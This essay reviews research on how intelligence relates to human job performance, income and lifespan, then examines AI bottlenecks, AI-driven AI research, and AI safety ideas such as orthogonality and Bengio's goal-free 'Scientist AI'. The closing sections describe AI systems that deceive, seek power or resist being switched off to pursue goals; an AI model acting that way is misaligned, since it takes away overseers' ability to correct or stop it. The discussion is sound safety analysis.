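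Ability seems to matter more when people are learning a job. It has long been a strong predictor of success in training, but Sackett and colleagues point out that nobody has yet rechecked those estimates for the same error. They also distinguish what people can do from what they usually do. In the 1980s, the US Army had observers record which steps soldiers got right in tasks such as repairing a radio. Most soldiers probably tried their hardest while someone was watching. Over an ordinary year, effort also affects performance, so ability should account for less of it.

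### The critics' reply

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that employers select people for ability even without testing it, because people with good qualifications or who interview well tend to have higher ability. People also move towards jobs that suit their abilities. The workers in any occupation are therefore more alike in ability than the general population, and leaving out the correction for this makes ability look less important than it is.

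Sackett and colleagues had already answered a similar criticism. They accept that range restriction can matter among existing employees, but calculate that it is substantial only when the measure originally used for hiring correlated above 0.70 with the test and the employer hired no more than one applicant in ten. They think few of the studies met both conditions.

Both sides could be right, because they have different groups in mind. An employer wants to know how well a test will sort applicants. Someone who wants to know how much ability matters in a job should compare people from the whole population, including those who would never apply. If the correlation is 0.22 among applicants whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, it would be about 0.32 in a population where the standard deviation is 15. So 0.22 is the better figure for an employer, but it probably underestimates how much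 ability contributes to the work.

Kulikowski's other main objection is that the 2022 revision didn't separate jobs by complexity. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, and their estimates ranged from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial work. These figures are probably all too high, since they relied on the same corrections, but their order may be right. If so, an average over all jobs could hide a strong link in the most complex ones. Complexity is a less convincing explanation for the drop in newer data, because the average correlation should have risen if jobs have become more complex since the 1970s.

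### Whether narrow abilities add anything

For decades, most researchers thought that adding scores on narrow abilities to a general score barely improved predictions of job performance. Christopher Nye and colleagues argued in 2022 that this was partly because the abilities tested most often were those that correlate most strongly with general ability.

Suppose a general test correlates with performance at 0.22 and a narrow test at 0.20. If the two tests correlate with each other at 0.8, using both raises the correlation with performance only from 0.220 to 0.224. If the tests correlate at 0.3, using both raises it to 0.26. When Nye and colleagues pooled studies of a wider range of abilities, the abilities least related to general ability added substantially to the prediction of how well people carried out their tasks, did in training and helped their colleagues.

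Psychologists who concluded that only *g* matters at work had therefore mostly compared it with measures that were nearly identical to it. The result supports the claim that intelligence can be broken down into separate scores, as Thurstone's ability profiles assumed, and gives employers a practical reason to care about those scores.

### Income and wealth

In 2007 Tarmo Strenze pooled studies that had tested people's intelligence and later recorded how successful they became. Intelligence correlated at 0.56 with how much education people got, 0.43 with the status of their occupation and 0.20 with their income. Intelligence was not a much better predictor of success than parents' social position or school grades. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the differences in income. We would expect the link with income to be weaker than the link with education, because many people with long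 educations choose work that doesn't pay especially well, such as teaching, and income also depends on where people live, how many hours they work and how their industry is doing.

The link with wealth is weaker still. Jay Zagorsky (2007) studied 7,403 Americans, mostly in their forties, whose test scores correlated at 0.30 with income and 0.16 with wealth. After he adjusted for factors such as income, education and inheritance, people with higher scores still earned more but were not clearly wealthier. This suggests that people with high scores are not much better at keeping their money. Intelligence could still help people get rich, because adjusting for income removes one of the main ways it could do so.

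Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues reported in 2023 that the link between ability and pay disappears among the highest earners. They compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the army's test for conscripts. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

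It is unsurprising that the top 1% of earners averaged only one standard deviation above the mean in ability. On a scale where earnings follow a bell curve, this group averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in earnings. If ability correlates at 0.4 with earnings on that scale, the group's average ability should be 0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07 standard deviations above the mean. It is surprising, though, that ability stopped rising with earnings. The army's nine-point scale may be part of the reason, since its top category includes about 4% of men and doesn't separate the very able from the exceptionally able.

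Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö looked in Finland and Norway for the plateau found in Sweden and reported in 2024 that the relationship between ability and pay was, if anything, steeper at the top. If high pay in general had little to do with ability, the plateau should appear in all three countries, which are similar and have military testing. The Swedish result may reflect something particular to Sweden or to how the researchers measured pay, and it isn't a good basis for a general rule.

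### Test scores and national growth

The relationship between test scores and income looks much stronger across countries than across individuals. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann (2012) compared 50 countries' results in international mathematics and science tests with their economic growth from 1960 to 2000. A difference of one standard deviation in students' scores was associated with about two percentage points more growth a year. A country that grows at 3% a year instead of 1% for 40 years ends up about 2.2 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. Among individual workers, Hanushek and colleagues found in 2015 that an extra standard deviation in numeracy was associated with about 18% higher wages.

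More skilled people may make their colleagues more productive, invent things that others use or support better government, so skill could affect a country's income more than it affects one person's wage. But growing countries can also afford better schools, and good institutions could improve both schools and growth. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to rule out these explanations in several ways. For example, they found that immigrants to the United States from countries with high test scores earned more, but only if they had gone to school in their home country.

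Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) pointed out that many of the students whose scores were used were not yet working for most of the period of growth that the scores were supposed to explain. When Komatsu and Rappleye compared scores with growth in the years that followed, the relationship was much weaker.

Other studies of growth use national IQs that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published from 2002 onwards, which are much less reliable. In their first book, Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for only 81 of the 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. According to critics, the one for Equatorial Guinea consisted of children in a home for the developmentally disabled in Spain. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues systematically reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average IQ of about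 82, whereas Lynn had claimed less than 70. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. In 2020 Cory Clark and colleagues retracted their paper in *Psychological Science* partly because it relied on these data. The school tests have proper samples, so the case for a link between skills and growth should be judged on them.

### How long people live

*Intelligence in youth and all-cause-mortality* (Calvin, Deary and colleagues, 2010) pooled 16 studies that tested people's intelligence in childhood or youth and then tracked deaths. The studies covered about 1.1 million people and 22,453 deaths. Each additional standard deviation of intelligence went with a 24% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 23% to 25%), as summarised in *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* (Der and Deary, 2018). This is a hazard ratio of 0.76, which means that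 at any given age, people died at 0.76 times the rate of those who had scored one standard deviation lower. If the pattern holds across the range, the ratio for a difference of two standard deviations would be 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58.

The fullest evidence comes from Scotland, where teachers gave a 45-minute reasoning test to nearly every 11-year-old on 4 June 1947. Researchers have since traced their lives. Čukić, Brett and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, found a hazard ratio of 0.80. About 45% of the lowest-scoring fifth survived to 79, compared with 65% of the highest-scoring fifth. The risk of death fell steadily as scores rose across the whole range, so the link is not just due to a few children with severe disabilities who died young.

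Calvin, Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, divided the deaths among 65,765 members of the same group by cause:

| Cause of death | Hazard ratio per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.75 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Stroke | 0.76 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Injury | 0.81 | 0.75–0.86 |
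| Smoking-related cancers | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Digestive disease | 0.82 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Dementia | 0.84 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Suicide | 0.87 | 0.74–1.02 |
| Other cancers | 0.96 | 0.93–1.00 |

The difference between the two groups of cancers suggests that smoking helps explain the link between childhood scores and death. Children with higher scores were less likely to become regular smokers, and those who did were more likely to quit. But smoking is only part of the explanation. In a smaller Scottish study, adjusting for smoking weakened the link by half for lung cancer, but by only 12–27% for most causes of death. Safer work may explain some of the rest. Many people in this generation started work in mines, shipyards and factories, and Calvin and colleagues suggest that the link could be weaker among people born later.

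Managing an illness also takes planning and reasoning, so ability may matter most for diseases that patients largely treat themselves. *Cognitive function in adolescence and the risk for premature diabetes* gives this some support, using data on 2.28 million Israelis who took a cognitive test at 16 to 19, before military service. The lowest-scoring fifth later died at 1.84 times the rate of the highest-scoring fifth overall, and at 7 times the rate from causes related to diabetes. Adjusting for education, body mass and other differences reduced these ratios, and only 457 of the deaths were related to diabetes.

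### Childhood and family

Growing up poor could both lower a child's test score and shorten their life, which would link the two even if neither affected the other. Calvin and colleagues had childhood data for about 4,000 of the Scots, including their fathers' occupations, how crowded their homes were and how often they missed school. Adjusting for these factors weakened the links between test scores and early death by 7–26%.

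*Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample* (Iveson, Čukić and colleagues, 2017) compared brothers and sisters to account for parts of home life that three crude measures can't capture. The study followed 727 people from the 1947 survey and 1,580 of their younger siblings, who took the same test at about 11. Each additional standard deviation of IQ was associated with a 24% lower risk of death across the whole group, and a 21% lower risk when people were compared only with their own siblings. The second figure has a wide confidence interval, from 8% to 32%, but it is still good evidence that income, neighbourhood and other things siblings share are not the main explanation.

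Charles Murray compared the incomes of siblings and found that those with higher test scores tended to earn more than their brothers and sisters. Siblings can still differ in ways that affect both their scores and their later lives, such as an illness in early childhood.

Childhood circumstances seem to matter more in an American study. Yu, Haynie and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk*, followed 49,853 people whose mothers had joined a pregnancy study between 1959 and 1966. Most took an IQ test at age 7. By their fifties, 7% of the group had died. Each additional standard deviation of IQ was associated with a 25% lower risk of death, or 15% lower after the researchers adjusted for hardship in childhood, health at birth and the parents' background.

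The link also differed between groups, and was strongest among children who had experienced little hardship (hazard ratio 0.77). Among the 8,731 children who lived in poverty and whose parents had separated, the hazard ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.05), so a high score seems to have given them little protection. Two other groups with several kinds of hardship also showed no clear link, but each had fewer than 2,000 people, too few to tell whether a link existed.

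### A well-made body

Genes might affect both intelligence and health. Čukić and colleagues cite a twin study that estimated that genes could account for 85–95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan. This is compatible with the sibling study, because brothers and sisters share only about half of the genetic variants on which people differ.

Genes can link intelligence to a longer life in two ways. They may affect intelligence, which leads people to smoke less and get safer jobs. Or they may affect the brain and the rest of the body separately. Under this second explanation, called the system integrity hypothesis, a high test score is a sign of a body that works well in general, so raising someone's score would not lengthen their life.

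Der and Deary looked for evidence of this in reaction times. They followed 1,350 people from the Glasgow area who, at 56, had taken an intelligence test and pressed buttons as quickly as possible when a light came on. Over the next 29 years, 833 of them died. Scoring one standard deviation lower on the intelligence test was associated with a 29% higher risk of death, and being one standard deviation slower at choosing between four buttons with a 30% higher risk. Adjusting for sex, smoking and social class reduced these figures to 23% and 24%.

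Pressing a button requires almost no knowledge or reasoning, so being good at it seems unlikely to help someone follow medical advice. Reaction time was also only weakly related to the general genetic factor in the UK Biobank data, though that was a different task. The result therefore supports the idea that test scores partly reflect the condition of the body. A study of children would provide stronger support, because by age 56 an undiagnosed heart or lung disease may already slow people's reactions and lower their test scores.

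### What an extra year of school does

Schooling can change test scores, so researchers can use it to study what follows when scores change. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. People who stay at school longer usually differ from those who leave, so researchers look for reasons for staying that are unrelated to the pupils.

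In September 1972, the school leaving age in England and Wales rose from 15 to 16. Davies, Dickson and colleagues (2023), in *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income*, compared UK Biobank participants born just before and just after the cutoff. The reform kept an extra 23 in every 100 at school, and they estimated that it led to 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 among those who stayed because of it (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.4). If the reform affected deaths only through that group, this equals 0.32 fewer deaths per 100 across the whole year group. People who had to stay at school also scored higher on an intelligence test decades later, smoked less and had higher household incomes.

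The estimate for deaths is probably much too high. Only 1.7% of all participants had died, and those born near the cutoff were among the youngest. UK Biobank also recruited only about 5% of the people it invited, and they were healthier and better educated than average. Using death records for the whole population, Damon Clark and Heather Royer (2013) found that raising the school-leaving age in 1947 and 1972 had little or no effect on how long people lived. Their data are better suited to the question, so the evidence that a year of school raises test scores and income is stronger than the evidence that it postpones death.

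Davies and colleagues also used genes in place of the reform. They added up 74 genetic variants that go with longer education, and asked whether people who inherited more of them had better lives. On this method, each extra year of education added 0.93 correct answers on a 13-question intelligence test and raised the share of people with a household income above £31,000 by 11 percentage points. It also appeared to make people a centimetre taller. Schooling can't make adults taller, and people with more of the variants were already more likely to be tall for their age at 10. The variants must therefore be linked to something besides education, perhaps because educated people tend to marry taller partners or because educated parents provide better food.

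Comparing siblings removes most of these problems, since chance determines which of their parents' genetic variants each sibling inherits. Howe, Rasheed and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Educational attainment, health outcomes and mortality*, using data from 72,932 siblings from Britain and Norway and results from a larger genetic study. Variants associated with longer education were still associated with lower body mass, less smoking and lower blood pressure. The estimate for mortality was too imprecise to show whether they were also associated with a lower risk of death.

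Even this can't show whether schooling or intelligence improves health. A genetic variant that makes a child quicker to learn will tend to keep her at school, and it could also help her stay healthy in ways unrelated to her extra schooling. The 1972 reform avoids that problem, but an extra year at school also brings qualifications and better-paid work, either of which could improve health without any change in ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary also found that older Scots with more schooling had an advantage in particular tests rather than in *g*.

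## What human outcomes do and do not say about the stakes of AI

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used research on human intelligence to argue that AI will "make everything we care about better". Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) pointed out that AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in, though that doesn't make him wrong. The argument in his essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, runs roughly as follows:

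1. Smarter people do better in almost every area of life, including work, income, health and raising children.
2. AI adds to the intelligence that people can use.
3. AI will therefore improve all these outcomes.

The premise about people is true on average, though some links, such as the one with job performance, are weak. Getting from that premise to the conclusion is harder.

### From one person to everyone

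The correlations compare people who live in the same society at the same time. Suppose ten people apply for a job and the highest scorer gets it. If all ten had scored 15 points higher, the same person would still get it. She might do the work better, which would help her employer, but her advantage over the other nine would be the same. Occupational status depends heavily on rank in this way, and income depends on it in part.

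Some of the link between intelligence and long life may also exist because high scores are partly a sign of a healthy body, as the studies of reaction time suggest. If so, an AI assistant can't give its user that part of the benefit.

During the twentieth century, average intelligence test scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries, a trend called the Flynn effect. People also became richer and lived longer. But better schools, food and medicine probably contributed to all these gains, so nobody can say how much of the increase in wealth and lifespan came from higher intelligence.

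Comparing individuals can also make intelligence look less valuable than it is, since an invention helps many people besides the inventor. Andreessen makes this kind of argument when he credits intelligence with science, technology and medicine. This argument is better than his argument from correlations, because a new medicine doesn't help one patient at another's expense. However, a society needs more than intelligence to turn an idea into a medicine and get it to patients.

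### From a person's test to a machine's

Tests predict how well people will do at work partly because people with one ability tend to have others. Someone who passes a law exam can usually also remember last week's meeting and notice that a client is hiding something, though the exam tests neither. A machine whose abilities are uneven may pass without being able to do either. For this reason, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that exams and benchmarks measure progress in AI methods but are a poor guide to economic impact.

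In a randomised trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would. Users often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

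### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects enormous benefits from AI, but he doesn't think they grow in proportion to intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes. Amodei proposed asking, similarly, what else a task requires when intelligence is plentiful. He has very intelligent AI in mind, since his definition of "powerful AI", repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

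*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his essay, lists five limits:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals take time to grow |
| Missing data | A physicist may need results from an accelerator that nobody has built |
| Complexity | Small errors make some systems unpredictable |
| People | A drug needs volunteers for a trial and permission for its sale |
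| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei thought that intelligence would get around many of these limits over time, for example through better experiments. He predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* finds even this too cautious, and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable.

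Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. Companies have to turn a new method into a product, and then other organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from it. Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more when they rearranged the factory around many small motors, which took decades.

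Reports from businesses so far fit this account. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise Andreessen for treating AI as something that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, those institutions will largely determine how fast the progress comes. But slow adoption doesn't imply a small eventual effect. *AI is not normal technology* accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case about benchmarks and slow adoption, but still argues that AI may change human life more than any earlier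 technology has.

### Bottlenecks in numbers

Suppose a programmer spends half her day writing code and half reviewing it, and every program needs both. If the two tasks have productivities *x* and *y*, her output is their harmonic mean,

2 ÷ (1/x + 1/y).

Her output is 1 when her productivity is 1 at both writing and reviewing code. If AI makes writing ten times as productive, output rises to 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1) = 1.82. If AI makes writing infinitely productive, output only doubles, because she still has to review the code.

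The result depends on how well more of one input can make up for less of another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 a program needs code and review in fixed proportions, and the harmonic mean corresponds to σ = 0.5. If AI makes a share *s* of the work infinitely productive and σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

| Share of the work that AI makes infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.25 |
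|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.6 |

In a 2026 talk at Stanford, the economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to software, which is about 2% of the American economy. Infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. Amodei's forecast for biology amounts to progress at ten times the usual rate. At σ = 0.5, AI could achieve that only if it took over at least 90% of the work, so the forecast fails if waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover makes up a fifth of the work. Measuring that share would therefore help show whether Amodei is right.

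The formula holds the amount of human work on each task fixed, so it can understate the gain. At σ = 0, a programmer who keeps reviewing code for half the day gains nothing when the code is written instantly. If she reviews all day instead, her output doubles.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks that automating intelligence could well speed up economic growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as computers had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti built a model of the whole economy on the same principle and fitted it to American history. In their simulations, explosive growth is possible, but with a delay of 75 years, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026). Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists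 talk past each other*, reports that the model forecasts 4% higher output by 2040.

The model assumes that machines will take over tasks at something like the historical pace. Bayesian Investor, a blog, objects that AI has broken with that pace because systems now learn skills that carry over from one task to another. Once human labour no longer limits output, the low elasticity matters much less. This objection holds for labour, but other inputs then become the limit. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources.

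Weak links give no such protection against harm. Jones points out that breaking one link can do great damage, so AI's risks may arrive before most of its benefits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

### More code, slightly more software

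Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers have adopted AI quickly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, tools that work alongside the developer, and tools that work alone.

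| Stage | Output relative to working without these tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Each stage combines the previous stage's output with more work, such as review, much of which people still do. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between that output and the added work, so extra code is a poor substitute for human attention.

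A study of four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. A larger share of the new apps had almost no users. The data can't show whether these apps were worse or users had not had time to discover them.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. Demirer and colleagues did, however, find no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead. They could not measure quality directly, and their data omit much of the software that companies write for their own use. Still, a fall from 17.3 to 1.3 is too large for these problems to explain easily. AI probably looks better in software than it would in other fields, because its tools are most advanced there.

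### AI that does AI research

If AI speeds up research on AI itself, its present limits may not last long. Independent tests suggest that AI does some parts of research much better than others. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that experts rated a language model's research ideas more highly than those of other experts. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea they had been assigned, which came from either a person or a model. When reviewers rated the results, scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four research papers from start to finish, and three attempts failed while the agents were running or evaluating experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list both taste (judgement about what is worth trying) and execution among AI's weaknesses in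 research.

AI companies' own tests also show mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but the models rarely solve complex debugging problems.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

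return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

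The actual effect seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. That makes the product of the three terms about 0.6, so the feedback helps but can't sustain an acceleration on its own.

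Even 9% may be too high. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but the trial is a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so it wouldn't speed up fourfold even if researchers became four times as productive.

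However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the gain had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, it would have grown by 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that the speed of progress alone isn't enough to detect one, because progress can be fast without being self-sustaining and can become self-sustaining before it visibly accelerates.

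An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making training programs faster, and improve much less at work where success is hard to measure. The feedback depends only on the abilities that help with AI research, but most of the outcomes in Andreessen's argument require other abilities as well.

### What happens to patients

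Health care has the clearest outcomes. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer errors of diagnosis and 13% fewer errors of treatment than clinicians without it. But patients of the clinicians with the tool were not clearly more likely to say afterwards that they felt better. Many people who visit such clinics recover whatever the clinician does, so it would take a very large study to detect a benefit.

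A randomised trial in Taiwan found that an AI system improved survival among hospital patients. The system read recordings of the heart's electrical activity and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that, of the 15,965 patients in the trial, 3.6% of those in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others, or seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The system had one narrow ability, prediction from a heart recording. It probably helped because the hospitals had the staff and intensive care beds to act on a warning, and it would have helped much less in a clinic without them.

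### If the missing abilities are the bottleneck

Small gains so far could mean that AI will never matter much for a job, or that one missing ability is holding back the rest. Suppose a job consists of two equally important tasks, and AI has raised productivity to 100 on the first but left it at 1 on the second. If output is the harmonic mean of the two, it is 1.98. Doubling productivity on the first task raises output only to 1.99, while doubling it on the second raises output to 3.92. If AI gained the missing ability and productivity on the second task also reached 100, output would be 100. A forecaster who extrapolated from the small effect of years of progress on the first task would badly underestimate that increase.

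Whether such a jump is likely depends on how separable the abilities are. If they mostly improve together, the missing one should develop without special effort. But GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and no better at storing long-term memories, which suggests that abilities may not improve together. In that case, someone would have to build the missing ability, as developers do when they add memory to a harness, and the benefits could come suddenly once it worked.

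No ability will help much if the bottleneck is a shortage of chips, a two-year drug trial or users who don't want another app. Better models could speed up code review if it is slow because AI code is unreliable, but not if it is slow because a company wants a person to take responsibility for each release. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies look for their own bottlenecks by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the people, twice the computing power, or both.

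## Whether ability can be built without goals or without dangerous skills

A missing ability can limit the benefits of AI, but it can also make a system safer. A model that knows nothing about viruses can't explain how to make one more infectious, and a model without goals of its own has no reason to deceive anyone. If abilities can be built separately, engineers might build a machine that predicts without having goals, or one that knows about medicine but not weapons. Otherwise, every gain in useful ability also adds to the power to do harm.

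### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. He explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) that he used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. A machine could be very good at all three and have making paperclips as its only final goal. There are exceptions, such as a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal.

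The thesis applies the mathematical split between beliefs and goals to minds that someone might build. It is a claim about what is possible, not about which goals a particular training method is likely to produce.

LeCun agrees that intelligence can be separated from the desire to dominate. On the podcast where he dismissed general intelligence, he called them "two different things," according to The Decoder. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued that the human drive to dominate comes from evolution and that people don't need to build it into machines. He expects people to stay in charge even of machines far more capable than themselves.

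Bostrom argued that even if intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, it doesn't bring kindness either, so developers can't count on a machine becoming good as it becomes smarter. A machine may also seek power without valuing it for its own sake. One whose only goal is to make paperclips will make fewer if someone switches it off or takes away its steel, so it has a reason to prevent both. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because machines with very different goals can need the same intermediate steps.

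Bostrom's argument depends on the machine planning far ahead with few limits on what it may do. It doesn't require a wish to dominate, which LeCun rightly says nobody has to build in. LeCun would build in limits on the machine's behavior as hard-wired costs, so they disagree mainly about how hard it is to specify those costs correctly.

### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research group, argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. The group proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have intelligence but no goals and very limited means.

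Today's AI systems combine ability with goals. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that language models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards the models for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. Self-preservation can become a goal without anyone adding it, because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal.

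Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose two changes to this training. One is to label most text as something that somebody said. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Red wine prevents heart disease." An ordinary language model learns to write such sentences. The Scientist AI would instead learn that a certain author made this claim on a certain date, and would have to explain why. A component called the Explainer generates possible explanations, such as that a wine company paid the author. These must include the possibility that the claim is true. The predictor estimates how probable each explanation is.

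The other change is never to reward a prediction for its consequences. Suppose someone asks the predictor whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 90% chance, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Trainers who waited for the outcome and rewarded correct forecasts would favour predictors that make their own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor only on a fixed set of data, so announcing a forecast couldn't improve the predictor's score. It could still estimate what would happen if it announced a 90% chance.

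Separate code that people can inspect would handle any searches or tool use the system needs. A guardrail would withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

### How strong the safety argument is

The main result, published in July 2026, is a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If one in a billion predictors at each level of error is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

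Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause mass harm. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

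Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, though, the number could be very different. If a single fault, such as failing to recognise flattery as harmful, produced all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. Neural networks often make the same mistake in many similar cases, so R could be much larger than the example suggests. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that R is small for any specific threat.

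The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes or any agent that someone builds around the predictor. The design it applies to is not yet fully worked out. For example, Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling of text must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

### Whether good prediction needs planning

Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe anyone can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts. Although they treat prediction and steering as different kinds of work, they argue in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that very good prediction takes planning. A physicist may realise halfway through building an experiment that it needs stronger magnets, and have to revise the plan. They also count choosing what to think about next as a kind of steering.

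Bengio and colleagues agree that a competitive system has to gather information, but they would leave this to people or to the inspectable code. If a learned component chose which tools to use, they would train it to reduce prediction errors and never to cause some effect in the world. The predictor would also check the Explainer's lines of thought by estimating how probable each statement is.

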